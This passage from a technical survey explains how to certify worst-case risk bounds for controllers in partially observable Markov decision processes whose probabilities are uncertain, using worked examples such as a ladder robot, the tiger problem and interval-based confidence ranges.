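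In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a robot moves in a grid four cells wide and three high. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. It can see only the color of its cell, and several cells share a color. A controller with four memory states moves the robot right three times and then up and down in the last column, where it is safe. The robot is safe forever if all three moves right succeed, which has probability $0.9^3=0.729$.

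The time is polynomial in the number of states, but a description with $n$ fluents has $2^n$ states. For such compact descriptions, even evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is PP-complete, which means it is about as hard as deciding whether most truth assignments satisfy a propositional formula.

Finding a controller with a given number of memory states is also decidable. If the controller doesn't randomize, there are finitely many to check. With five memory states, the tiger problem has ten combinations of memory state and observation. For each combination, the controller needs one of three actions and one of five next memory states, so there are $15^{10}$ controllers, about 577 billion. If the controller may randomize, its choice probabilities are unknown real numbers, which an algorithm can find using the methods for polynomial inequalities that also decide SDL queries. If no controller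 of the given size works, a larger one still might.

### Requiring certainty

For a finite-state controller, requirements that must hold with probability 1 are easier to check than a 5% bound, because whether an event in a finite Markov chain has probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Martin Chmelík and Mathieu Tracol used this to show that, for a broad family of requirements about infinite runs, one can decide whether some finite-state controller satisfies the requirement with probability 1. If such a controller exists, there is one of at most exponential size.

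Decidability depends on the restriction to finite memory. Suppose an agent must press a button infinitely often but jam the machine only finitely often. A press jams the machine if it hasn't settled since the last press. Each step of waiting halves the probability that it hasn't settled, but the agent can't see whether it has. A finite-state controller can't keep increasing its wait, so the probability of a jam never falls below some fixed level and the machine jams infinitely often. An agent with unlimited memory can wait one step, then two, then three, and so on. The expected number of jams is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many. If such plans are allowed, an algorithm has to determine whether infinite sums like this one converge, and the problem is undecidable again.

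Requirements of this kind are especially useful for incomplete models, because a proof for one completion covers every completion with the same possible transitions. A robot that retries until it succeeds will succeed with probability 1, whether each attempt works 90% or 1% of the time. An engineer needs to know only which transition probabilities are zero. If the description allows a probability to be either zero or positive, the engineer has to check both cases. Many plans can't meet such a strict requirement, including the tiger controller, which could never be certified as having zero risk.

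### Observations that reveal the state

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) restricts the POMDP instead of the plan. In a *weakly revealing* POMDP, whatever plan the agent follows, its observations determine the exact state infinitely often with probability 1. One example is a system that keeps resetting to a known state and signals each reset.

The algorithm ignores the probabilities in the agent's belief and tracks only the set of possible states, called the *belief support*. There are finitely many such sets, so they form a finite model that an algorithm can analyze. In general, this loses too much information. For example, if the belief support is always {A, B}, it doesn't show whether the agent keeps visiting B or has left it for good. In a revealing POMDP, the support keeps shrinking to a single state, so uncertainty can't build up indefinitely. Each time it does, the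 support contains as much information as the full belief.

A revelation may take a long time. Belly and colleagues show that, from any reachable belief, a POMDP with $n$ states has a positive probability of a revelation within $2^n-1$ steps (1,023 for ten states), and they construct examples where the wait is exponential. Some requirements remain undecidable even with revelations. The results also cover only requirements that must hold with probability 1, so they don't help decide whether a risk is at most 5%.

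In an experiment on a revealing version of the tiger problem, the exact algorithm did better than three deep reinforcement learning methods. Those methods were trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings, so the comparison doesn't show much about what learning could achieve. The authors conjecture that revelations are common in practice but leave this to future work.

### Checking a controller when probabilities are missing

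If a POMDP has missing probabilities, combining it with a given controller gives a *parametric Markov chain*, in which some transition probabilities are variables or expressions containing them. The linear equations for the risk keep the same form, but their coefficients now contain variables. As long as the set of possible transitions doesn't change, the solution is a *rational function*, meaning one polynomial divided by another. The formula for the tiger controller's risk at its first door is one example.

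Suppose a robot retries an action until it succeeds. Each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, which is at least 0.5. Each failure causes harm with probability $h$, which is at most 0.02, and harm ends the run. Let $r$ be the risk. The robot comes to harm if an attempt fails and either the failure causes harm or the robot tries again and comes to harm later, so

$$r=(1-p)\bigl(h+(1-h)\,r\bigr), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r=\frac{(1-p)h}{p+(1-p)h}.$$

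The risk decreases with $p$ and increases with $h$, so the worst completion has $p=0.5$ and $h=0.02$. The risk there is 0.01/0.51, about 0.0196. This certifies a 2% bound on the robot's risk, even with no limit on the number of attempts.

This assumes the robot always notices when it has succeeded. Suppose instead that its sensor misses a success with probability $m$, and the robot then starts over. The denominator becomes $p(1-m)+(1-p)h$. If $m$ can be as high as 0.1, the worst-case risk is 0.01/0.46, about 0.0217, so the certificate for 2% fails.

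In these examples the worst case is at an end of each range, but it can also lie inside a range. Suppose a valve opens with the same unknown probability $x$ each time, and harm occurs if it opens the first time but not the second. The risk is $x(1-x)$. If $x$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, the risk is 9% at both ends of the range but 25% in the middle. An engineer who tested only the extreme values would wrongly conclude that the plan meets a 10% bound.

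Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, study how hard it is to find values of the unknowns for which the probability of reaching a target meets a given threshold. If the number of unknowns is fixed, an algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the size of the chain. If the number is not fixed, the problem is as hard as the existential theory of the reals, which also covers the systems of inequalities in SDL. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, list this result for chains without loops and a threshold of 1/2, so the difficulty comes from multiplying unknowns together and not from plans that run forever.

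A plan can be certified only if no completion of the model has a risk strictly above the bound. For strict thresholds, Junges and colleagues prove only that finding a violation is NP-hard, so it may be somewhat easier than for non-strict thresholds. In either case, a large model with three uncertain numbers may be much easier to verify than a small one with fifty.

### Finding a controller that withstands changes in the model

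*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) considers how hard it is to find limited-memory strategies when the probabilities are uncertain. The systems can have several agents, some of which work together while the others may oppose them. With only one agent, the system is a POMDP.

In the paper's example, two companies share a river, and each can either treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its wastewater, the quality becomes high with probability 0.5 and low otherwise. If every probability may be off by up to 0.05, one company alone can no longer guarantee high quality at the next step with probability at least 0.5. If both companies treat their wastewater, they can still guarantee it with probability at least 0.95.

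Unknown probabilities may also be linked. In another version, the probability that the quality rises from normal to high is $0.5+x$, and the probability that it then stays high is $0.75-x$, where $x$ is between 0 and 0.25. The probability of high quality after two steps is $(0.5+x)(0.75-x)$, which is at least 0.375. If the description gave only a separate range for each probability, both could be 0.5 at once, and the guarantee would fall to 0.25.

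Berthon and colleagues compare two problems. In the first, agents observe the full state, and every strategy must satisfy a bound on reaching a target. In the second, agents have partial observations and limited memory, and at least one strategy must satisfy a temporal logic formula.

| What is uncertain | Every strategy, full observation | Some strategy, partial observation and limited memory |
|---|---|---|
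| Each probability, by up to a fixed amount | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^P$ |
| A fixed number of parameters | NP ∩ co-NP | $\Sigma_2^P$ |
| Any number of parameters | Universal theory of the reals | $\exists\forall\exists$ theory of the reals |

The class $\Sigma_2^P$ is one level above NP. It contains the problems that an algorithm could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with the help of a solver for NP problems. If the formula doesn't nest claims about strategies, as with a single risk bound, the problems in the first two rows are in NP. In the last row, the strategy may randomize, and the problem becomes a statement about real numbers with three alternating groups of quantifiers, which is far harder in practice. These are upper bounds, and the paper leaves open whether the problems are this hard. With unlimited memory, the problem is undecidable.

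The paper is about strategies that work despite changes in the probabilities, but its weaker formal definition requires only a suitable strategy for each choice of probabilities, possibly a different one each time. As the tiger sensor with swapped wires showed, that isn't enough for a certificate. The NP result fits the stronger requirement well, because an algorithm can guess one strategy and then check it against all the perturbations.

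### Combining sampling with model checking

Checking a controller is much easier than finding one, so an engineer can search with a method that gives no guarantees and then verify the result. Chakraborty and colleagues do this in CPLUS. Its planner, DESPOT, simulates possible futures and suggests an action for any given history. CPLUS builds a small controller from these suggestions, and the model checker Storm computes the controller's risk. If the risk exceeds the allowed bound, Storm returns a set of harmful runs whose combined probability also exceeds it. CPLUS searches these runs for a point where the controller and DESPOT would act differently, gets more suggestions from DESPOT and builds a new controller.

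The robot in the grid must stay safe with probability at least 0.7. At the start, the planner suggests moving right, so the first controller always moves right. After four moves, the robot has left the grid with probability $0.9^4$, about 0.656. Storm reports this, and CPLUS adds the planner's suggestions for later steps. The next controller is the one with four memory states, which keeps the robot safe with probability 0.729.

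Storm checks every controller before CPLUS returns it, so any returned controller meets the bound regardless of the planner's quality. CPLUS also has a *relative completeness* theorem, which guarantees that it will find a controller if the planner follows a strategy that a finite-state controller can reproduce and that meets the threshold with some margin. Without such a planner, CPLUS may stop without a result or run forever.

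The margin is there because DESPOT maximizes discounted reward, which gives less weight to later events. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments, harm after 50 steps counts about 8% as much as immediate harm. The planner could therefore suggest actions that are dangerous in the long run. Storm would reject the resulting controller, so the search would fail rather than produce a false certificate. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't calculate the margin for its examples.

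Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with two existing methods: Storm's search through belief states and PAYNT, a program that tries controllers of increasing size. In their grid tests, a robot that can't tell safe cells apart has to avoid holes. They used five random grids of each size. With a required safety probability of 0.2, CPLUS succeeded on every grid. With 0.5, it succeeded on all five 5 × 5 grids but on none of the five 20 × 20 grids. PAYNT solved four of those five in about a hundredth of a second each, because a controller with a single memory state was enough. Storm explored millions of beliefs without finding a useful plan.

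CPLUS did better where the controller needed more memory. In one task, a robot has to move right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory states in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none within its ten-minute limit. Storm found a plan for this task in about a second, and for every problem that CPLUS solved in the main experiments, Storm or PAYNT also found a plan that met the threshold. CPLUS's advantage is that it can produce a compact controller when PAYNT can't. In a card game where Storm's plan covered 2,526 beliefs, CPLUS used that plan as its source of suggestions and found a controller with 108 memory states.

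The thresholds in the tests are also low for safety, since a safety probability of 0.5 allows a 50% risk. The hallway tasks have a threshold of 0.99, but for reaching a target.

CPLUS needs a complete POMDP. If the model is incomplete, an engineer could give the planner one plausible completion and then check the resulting controller as a parametric Markov chain. A bad guess about the missing probabilities could make the search fail, but it couldn't invalidate a certificate, because the check would cover every completion. With many unknowns, an exact check may take too long, and the engineer would need the more conservative bounds that robust POMDP solvers compute.

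## Does it matter how the gaps in the model are filled?

A certificate has to hold in every completion of the model. An engineer could instead use a less demanding method, such as filling each gap with one plausible value or averaging over many. A stricter requirement also allows for probabilities that may change while the plan is running. For the same plan and description, these choices can give risks that differ by a factor of almost six.

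Suppose a robot climbs a ladder with three rungs. Each attempt to reach the next rung succeeds with probability $p$, and the description states only that $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.9. If the robot slips on either of the first two attempts, the climb ends without harm. If it slips on the third, it falls far enough to break. Harm therefore occurs exactly when the first two attempts succeed and the third fails. If $p$ stays the same throughout, the risk is

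$$r(p)=p^2(1-p).$$

| How the gap is filled | Value of $p$ on the three attempts | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average over a uniform prior | Unknown but fixed, all values equally likely | 0.110 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Worst fixed value | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.148 |
| Worst changing values | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.648 |

The plan passes a 12% bound only if the engineer averages, and it fails a 15% bound only if $p$ can change between attempts.

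### Choosing the most even probabilities

The principle of maximum entropy selects the most evenly spread distribution that fits the description, which is the one that maximizes the entropy $H(b)=-\sum_w b(w)\ln b(w)$. The agent in Rens and colleagues' 2017 architecture uses this principle to complete its model. In one of their examples, an action leads to one world with probability 0.4 and to another with probability 0.3, and the description gives no probabilities for the other two worlds. The agent divides the remaining 0.3 equally, giving each 0.15. Each of the ladder robot's attempts has two outcomes, so the most even value of $p$ is 0.5.

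(The paper's formal definition rules out a distribution only if it contradicts an exact probability in the description. It would therefore choose 0.5 even for an action that is known to succeed at least 80% of the time. The surrounding text suggests that limits should count too, which would give 0.8.)

A weakness of this approach is that the calculated risk for the same robot depends on how the engineer lists the outcomes. If the description distinguishes a slip to the left from a slip to the right, there are three outcomes, so $p$ becomes 1/3 and the risk falls to 0.074. If the description instead distinguishes two ways of succeeding and has only one way of slipping, $p$ becomes 2/3 and the risk rises to 0.148, which is the worst case for a fixed $p$.

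How the gaps are filled matters less if the guess affects only the choice of plan, because an engineer can still check the plan against every completion of the model. In the architecture by Rens and colleagues, the agent answers queries about the environment's dynamics by SDL entailment, so the guess doesn't affect those answers either.

However, the agent also uses the completed sensor model to update its beliefs. When it later answers a query about its current situation, it reasons from beliefs that depend on the guessed parts of that model. The answer may follow from those beliefs and still be wrong under other completions.

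### Averaging over a prior

Another option is to put a probability distribution, called a prior, over the unknown value. If every value of $p$ between 0.2 and 0.9 is equally likely, the average risk is

$$\frac{1}{0.7}\int_{0.2}^{0.9}p^2(1-p)\,dp\approx 0.110.$$

The average risk is lower than the risk at the average value of $p$, which is 0.136 at $p = 0.55$. This is because each success is evidence that $p$ is high. The probability that an attempt fails is 0.45 before the climb but 0.32 after two successes.

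Bayes-adaptive POMDPs, which Stéphane Ross, Joelle Pineau and colleagues developed, build this kind of learning into the model. The state includes a count of how often each outcome has occurred, and these counts determine the probability of the next outcome. For example, starting with counts of one success and one failure is equivalent to a uniform prior on the success probability $p$ between 0 and 1. The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. If it does, the counts become two and one, so the second succeeds with probability 2/3. If that also succeeds, the third fails with probability 1/4. The risk is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which equals the average of $p^2(1-p)$ under the uniform prior.

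If the agent can't see which outcome occurred, it doesn't know which count to increase, so it keeps a belief over combinations of states and counts. The result is a complete POMDP, and methods for complete models apply to it. However, the counts can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many states unless the horizon is fixed.

The average has a clear meaning when the prior describes a real population. If a factory makes robots whose values of $p$ are spread evenly over the range, about 11% of them will break on their first climb. But Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, warn that averaging under an arbitrary prior can hide poor performance in one of the candidate models. In the ladder example, the average risk meets a 12% bound, but the risk is above 12% for $p$ from about 0.48 to 0.82, almost half the range.

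An engineer who can't justify a particular prior could require the bound to hold under every prior. The average risk under a prior can't exceed the highest risk among the values it covers, and a prior that puts all its weight on $p=2/3$ reaches that maximum. Requiring the bound under every prior is therefore the same as requiring it for every fixed value of $p$.

### Fixed and changing probabilities

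Researchers often describe the worst case as a game against an opponent called nature, who chooses the unknown probabilities to harm the agent. Under *static* uncertainty, nature chooses once for the whole run. Under *dynamic* uncertainty, nature can choose again at every step. On the ladder, a static opponent has to use the same success probability for every attempt, and the most harmful choice is 2/3, which keeps both success and failure reasonably likely. A dynamic opponent can make the first two attempts as likely as possible to succeed and the third as likely as possible to fail, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648.

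Entailment in SDL is static, since a single structure applies to the whole plan. But SDL treats the probabilities in different worlds as separate unknowns, and the ladder robot starts each attempt from a different height. If the engineer writes the range 0.2 to 0.9 as a law for all heights, one structure can have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 at three different heights. The strongest bound the description entails is therefore 0.648, the same as in the dynamic case.

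To prove a better bound in SDL, the engineer can list candidate values and state that a single one of them applies at every height. For example, the list could contain the 71 values from 0.20 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01. The highest risk among them is just over 14.8%, at $p=0.67$. Any other value in the range is within 0.005 of a candidate, and the risk can differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points over that distance. The query and this calculation together prove a bound of 15.2% for every fixed $p$ in the range.

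The assumption that unknowns in different states, or for different actions, are unrelated is called *rectangularity*. Garud Iyengar showed in 2005 that if the agent can see the state and the unknowns are rectangular, static and dynamic uncertainty give the same best guaranteed reward, for a finite horizon or with discounting. In that setting, the agent has an optimal plan that depends only on the current state, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice when the agent returns to a state. The static bound of 0.148 is still unsafe in a changing environment, because it depends on a link between the three attempts. Rectangularity removes that link, which raises the static bound to 0.648.

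### Stickiness

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the equality fails when the agent can't see the state. The paper places static and dynamic uncertainty at opposite ends of a range it calls *stickiness*. For each unknown probability, a stickiness function specifies when nature's current choice becomes permanent. The function can depend on what nature observes and on the agent's action. Every choice is permanent from the start under full stickiness, and no choice ever becomes permanent under zero stickiness.

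In their delivery drone example, a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so full stickiness is appropriate. Wind changes during the flight, so zero stickiness is appropriate. An intermediate case is a city deciding where to put monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones. The probability of detection can change while the city tries out different positions, but it becomes fixed once the city makes its final choice.

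In an intermediate case of the ladder example, $p$ can change after the first attempt but not after the second. Nature then chooses 0.9 for the first attempt and 0.5 for the other two, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225.

Bovy and colleagues prove that stickiness matters even when the unknowns are rectangular by constructing a small robust POMDP with two unknown probabilities, $p$ and $q$. The agent receives one of two equally likely signals and later chooses between actions $a$ and $b$. After one signal, what happens next depends on $p$ with probability 0.9 and on $q$ with probability 0.1. After the other signal, it depends only on $q$.

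With zero stickiness, nature can choose a different $q$ after each signal, and the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 65½. With full stickiness, nature must use the same $q$ after both signals, so the agent can do better by choosing $a$ with probability 7/10 instead of 2/3 after the signal that depends only on $q$. Any change in $q$ that lowers the agent's reward after one signal then raises it by the same amount after the other, and the guarantee rises to 66⅔.

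That difference is less than 2%, far smaller than on the ladder, but it changes which plan is best. If $q$ can change and can be as high as 0.9, the plan for full stickiness can earn as little as 62⅔, which is less than the plan for zero stickiness guarantees.

The order of moves can also matter. In another of their examples, action $a$ succeeds with probability $p$ and action $b$ with probability $1-p$. If nature sees the agent's action before choosing $p$, it can always make that action the worse one, and the agent's expected reward is 30. If nature must choose $p$ without seeing the action, the agent can toss a coin and guarantee an expected reward of 150. For a plan that never randomizes, the order makes no difference as long as nature can see everything the agent sees, because nature can then predict each action.

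Engineers need to check which of these assumptions a solver makes. Of the six solution methods that Bovy and colleagues classify, four use zero stickiness and let nature see the action, and two use full stickiness and make nature choose first. One of the four, by Soroush Saghafian, is meant for a single fixed model, but its algorithm lets the model change at every step.

### When a dynamic bound is merely cautious

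A dynamic opponent can keep the same value at every step, so a certificate under dynamic uncertainty is also valid if the probabilities are fixed. The reverse doesn't hold. If an engineer certifies the ladder robot for a 15% bound by assuming a fixed $p$, and the rungs turn out to be dry at the bottom and icy at the top, the true risk could be as high as 64.8%.

When the cause of the uncertainty is fixed, such as a manufacturing defect, a dynamic bound errs only on the side of caution. A plan that meets the bound has a valid certificate, but a plan may fail it because of a combination of values that can't occur. Only a static calculation can settle whether the failure is real.

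The more cautious assumption does not raise the worst-case risk when the same value is worst at every step, as with the tiger controller and the robot that retries an action until it succeeds. The two bounds differ when a plan causes harm only if a probability is high at one point and low at another, as in the ladder example.

A dynamic bound is the right one when the probabilities could follow any pattern within their ranges, or when a real opponent can influence them. A static bound can still hold when the probabilities change. Suppose gusts of wind redraw $p$ independently from the same distribution before each attempt. Each attempt then succeeds with the average probability, whatever happened before, so the risk is the same as if $p$ were fixed at that average and can't exceed 0.148. A trend can raise the risk above this bound. If a draining battery lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.7 and then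 to 0.5, the risk is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315.

An engineer who knows how fast a probability can drift can get a tighter bound. If $p$ can change by at most 0.1 between attempts, the worst sequence is about 0.82, 0.72 and 0.62, with a risk of 0.224. That is well above the static bound but about a third of the fully dynamic one.

### Finite lists of candidate models

Sometimes the uncertainty is between a few complete models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of conservation experts who disagree about how an endangered bird population will respond to different actions. A multi-environment POMDP is a finite list of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. They may differ in their transition probabilities, sensors, rewards and starting beliefs. One of them is the true environment for the whole run, but the agent doesn't know which,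 and there is no prior over the list.

Solvers for ranges of probabilities are a poor fit for lists of candidate models. Suppose one expert says that the ladder robot's $p$ is 0.2 and another says that it is 0.9. The risk is 0.032 if the first expert is right and 0.081 if the second is, so the plan meets a 10% bound in both environments. Many solvers also include every value between the candidates, which raises the worst case to 0.148, at a $p$ of 2/3 that neither expert proposed. If the solver also lets $p$ change at each step, the worst case rises to 0.648, which requires the second expert to be right about the first two rungs and the first expert to be right about the last one.

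Checking a given plan against a list of $n$ environments takes $n$ ordinary checks. Finding a plan is harder because it has to work in all of them. Bovy and colleagues turn the list into a single POMDP and treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses a plan and nature chooses the initial belief over the environments. Each plan that doesn't randomize has an expected reward in each environment, and a linear program uses these rewards to find the mixture of plans with the highest expected reward in its worst environment. With a reward of −1 for harm and 0 otherwise, this mixture has the lowest worst-case risk.

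A mixture of plans can be better than any single plan. In an example from Brice and colleagues, action $a$ earns 1 in one environment and nothing in the other, while action $b$ does the reverse. Choosing between them by a coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, but either action alone guarantees nothing. This guarantee holds only before the toss, because afterwards the agent follows a plan that earns nothing in one of the environments. A mixture can therefore meet a risk bound before execution even if some of its plans don't.

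Brice and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most $n$ plans is always enough for $n$ environments. They use this result to show that, for a fixed horizon, deciding whether some plan guarantees a given reward in every environment is PSPACE-complete. The problem is already PSPACE-complete for an ordinary POMDP, so by this measure, having several possible environments doesn't make it harder. The agent keeps a separate belief for each environment, without assigning probabilities to the environments themselves, and drops an environment when it observes something that couldn't have happened there.

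In practice, the list can add a lot of computing time. Bovy and colleagues tested their approximate solver on a task in which a rover has to work out which rocks are worth sampling, with a different set of good rocks in each environment. With two environments, the solver took two to five times as long as solving both separately, and with four it took 65 times as long. A version of the bird problem with three states, three actions and three experts took 34 minutes, and the versions with four or five states didn't finish within an hour. The researchers chose difficult examples because most of the random models they generated were easy to solve. Brice and colleagues report that their newer algorithm is significantly faster.

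The problem changes if the requirement must hold with probability 1 and the agent can see the state but not which environment it is in. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) studies plans that reach a target with probability 1 in every environment. Deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, while the same problem for general POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete, which researchers believe is harder. Polynomial space is enough here because an environment the agent has ruled out stays ruled out, so the agent's uncertainty about the environment can only shrink. The plan itself may still need memory exponential in the number of environments.

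For requirements of this kind, van der Vegt and colleagues note that having a prior over the environments makes no difference. An average of probabilities equals 1 only if every probability with positive weight is 1. A plan that succeeds with probability 1 on average therefore succeeds with probability 1 in every environment with positive prior probability, whatever weights the engineer chose.

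## How are guarantees computed from ranges of probabilities?

Most solvers for incomplete models take a range for each unknown probability, such as 0.80 to 0.90 for a sensor's accuracy. The ranges usually come from test data. The solver then finds the most harmful probabilities that the ranges allow, one step of the plan at a time.

### From counts to ranges

To estimate how often an action leads from one state to another, an engineer counts how many times the agent took the action in the first state and how many of those times it reached the second. The data must include the states, even if the agent won't see them when it runs the plan. For example, a robot could drive around a test hall where ceiling cameras record its true position. In the tiger problem, a keeper who knows where the tiger is could write down what the agent hears.

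The observed share $\hat p$ is only an estimate of the true probability $p$. If the engineer runs $n$ independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To get a range that misses $p$ with probability at most $\gamma$, set the right-hand side equal to $\gamma$ and solve for $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

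With 1,000 trials and 99% confidence ($\gamma=0.01$), the range extends about 0.0515 on either side of the estimate. Halving its width takes four times as many trials.

A certificate needs all the ranges in the model to be right. If there are 20 and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard solution: choose a total error probability $\delta$ and divide it equally among the ranges. With $\delta=0.01$, 20 ranges and 1,000 trials for each combination of state and action, each range extends about 0.064 on either side of the estimate. With a million ranges, this grows only to about 0.098. Collecting the data is the bigger difficulty, because every combination of state and action needs its own 1,000 trials. If the agent never tried an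 action in some state, the range there is 0 to 1.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events. If a robot completes 1,000 trials without a crash, the inequality still gives an upper bound of 0.0515 on the crash probability. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit here is about 0.0053. At that crash probability, all 1,000 trials would be crash-free only 0.5% of the time.

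The statistical method used to bound a sensor's accuracy can determine whether a plan is certified. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem hears the tiger on the correct side in 850 of 1,000 trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.799 on the sensor's accuracy, so the controller that waits for a lead of two has a worst-case risk of 6.0% at the first door. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives a lower bound of about 0.819 and a worst-case risk of 4.7%, so only this method certifies that the risk is at most 5%.

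### A guarantee with two probabilities

Let $M^*$ be the true environment and $r$ the worst-case risk of the plan $\pi$ over all the ranges. If the true environment has the assumed states and the trials are independent, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{data}}\bigl(\mathrm{Risk}_{M^*}(\pi)\le r\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

For the tiger controller, the risk at the first door is at most 4.7%, with 99% confidence. The 4.7% limits the risk when the agent runs the plan, and the 99% is the confidence in the range calculated from the data. If many engineers each ran 1,000 trials and calculated a range, at least 99% of them would get a range that contains the true accuracy, so their bounds on the risk would be valid. The other engineers' bounds might be false, with no limit on how high the true risk could be.

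An engineer who cares about harm from either cause can add the two risks. Suppose the engineer will run a plan only if its worst-case risk is at most 5%, with $\delta=0.01$. Before the data comes in, the probability that the engineer runs the plan and it causes harm is at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. A certificate for a risk of one in a million therefore gives much weaker assurance than it appears to if its confidence is only 99%. But reducing $\delta$ from 1% to one in a million takes less than three times as many trials for a range of the same width.

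If every range contains the true probability, the guarantee holds for every plan. The engineer can therefore check a thousand plans against the same ranges, or let a solver search for the best one, without losing any confidence. But if the engineer keeps collecting data and recalculating the ranges until a plan passes, each attempt needs its own share of $\delta$, because each new set of ranges is another chance to be wrong.

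### The worst case in one step

Suppose an action has three possible next states, and the risk from each is already known.

| Next state | Risk from there | Range | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Damaged | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Crashed | 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |

Nature, the imagined opponent, first gives each state its lowest allowed probability. These add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. Nature gives as much as possible to the most dangerous state, which takes 0.2 before it reaches its upper limit. The remaining 0.1 goes to the next most dangerous. The worst-case risk is

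$$0.5\times 0+0.2\times 0.1+0.3\times 1=0.32.$$

If nature instead gave the spare 0.3 to the safe state, the risk would be only 0.11.

This method only has to sort the next states by risk, which is much faster than trying every extreme combination of probabilities, or *corner*. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of corners in an unfavorable case. With 21 next states, each with a probability between 1/22 and 3/22, there are about 3.9 million.

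For a plan with a fixed horizon, the solver works backward from the last step. If $r_k(s)$ is the worst-case risk from state $s$ with $k$ steps left, and $\mathcal{P}(s)$ is the set of probabilities that the ranges allow there, then

$$r_{k+1}(s)=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,r_k(s'),$$

with the risk set to 1 in harmful states.

For a plan that can run forever, the solver can repeat this step until the numbers almost stop changing. If they start at zero, they approach the true worst case from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk. For example, the robot that retries an action until it succeeds has a success probability of at least 0.5 per attempt and a harm probability of at most 0.02 per failure. Its calculated worst-case risk is 1.00% after one step, 1.49% after two and 1.73% after three, and it approaches 1.96%. Stopping after the second step would give an upper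 bound of 1.5%, which is too low.

A safer way to finish is to guess a slightly higher risk for each state and apply the step once more. If none of the numbers go up, the guesses are all valid upper bounds. For the robot, a guess of 2% gives 0.5 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 1.98%, which is below 2% and so proves the 2% bound. Anyone can repeat this check without trusting the solver.

### Checking a controller when the state is hidden

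The same calculation works for a finite-state controller that can't see the state. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) combines the controller with a robust POMDP, whose transition probabilities lie in ranges. The result is a *robust Markov chain*, which has the same pairs of world state and memory state as the chain for an ordinary POMDP, but its transition probabilities also lie in ranges. The controller chooses its actions from observations alone, but the analysis follows the true states, so it doesn't need to calculate beliefs. If the observation probabilities are also uncertain, the engineer can make the last observation part of the state, which turns them into uncertain transition probabilities.

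Galesloot and colleagues prove that this method never underestimates the worst case. The method can overestimate it, because it allows the probabilities for the same state of the world to vary with the controller's memory.

Suppose a valve causes harm if it opens on the first attempt but not the second, and its probability $x$ of opening is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the valve closes by itself between attempts, it is in the same state before both, and only the controller's memory has changed. If $x$ is the same for both attempts, the worst-case risk is 25%, at $x = 0.5$. The robust Markov chain allows $x$ to be 0.9 for the first attempt and 0.1 for the second, which gives a risk of 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 81%. The chain also allows dynamic uncertainty, so a certificate computed from it remains valid if the probabilities change during the run.

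Because the controller is fixed, only the probabilities can vary within their ranges, and linear programming can find the worst case in polynomial time. The computation covers every pair of a model state and a memory state, so a controller with ten memory states and a model with thousands of states produce tens of thousands of pairs, which is manageable.

### Searching for a robust controller

In 2021, Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues published a method for finding robust controllers by convex optimization. The user chooses the number of memory states, and the method solves for the controller's choice probabilities. The bound must hold for every probability in every range, which gives infinitely many constraints. But finding the worst case for one step is a linear program, so it has a dual, a second linear program whose solutions bound the first one's optimal value. The method replaces the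 infinitely many constraints with a finite set that requires a dual solution to exist.

These constraints still multiply the controller's choice probabilities by the risks from the next states, and both are unknown. The method replaces the constraints with linear approximations near the current controller, solves the resulting program, and repeats. It stops at a controller that small changes can't improve, although a very different controller might be much better.

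Galesloot and colleagues' method doesn't fix the structure of the controller's memory in advance. Their algorithm, rFSCNet, repeats the following steps:

1. It picks one POMDP within the ranges and computes a good action for each belief, using a fast approximation. One option, QMDP, assumes that the agent will see the state after its next action.
2. It simulates this plan and trains a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate the plan's actions.
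3. It groups similar memories of the network together. Each group becomes one memory state of a controller.
4. It calculates the controller's worst-case cost on the robust Markov chain.
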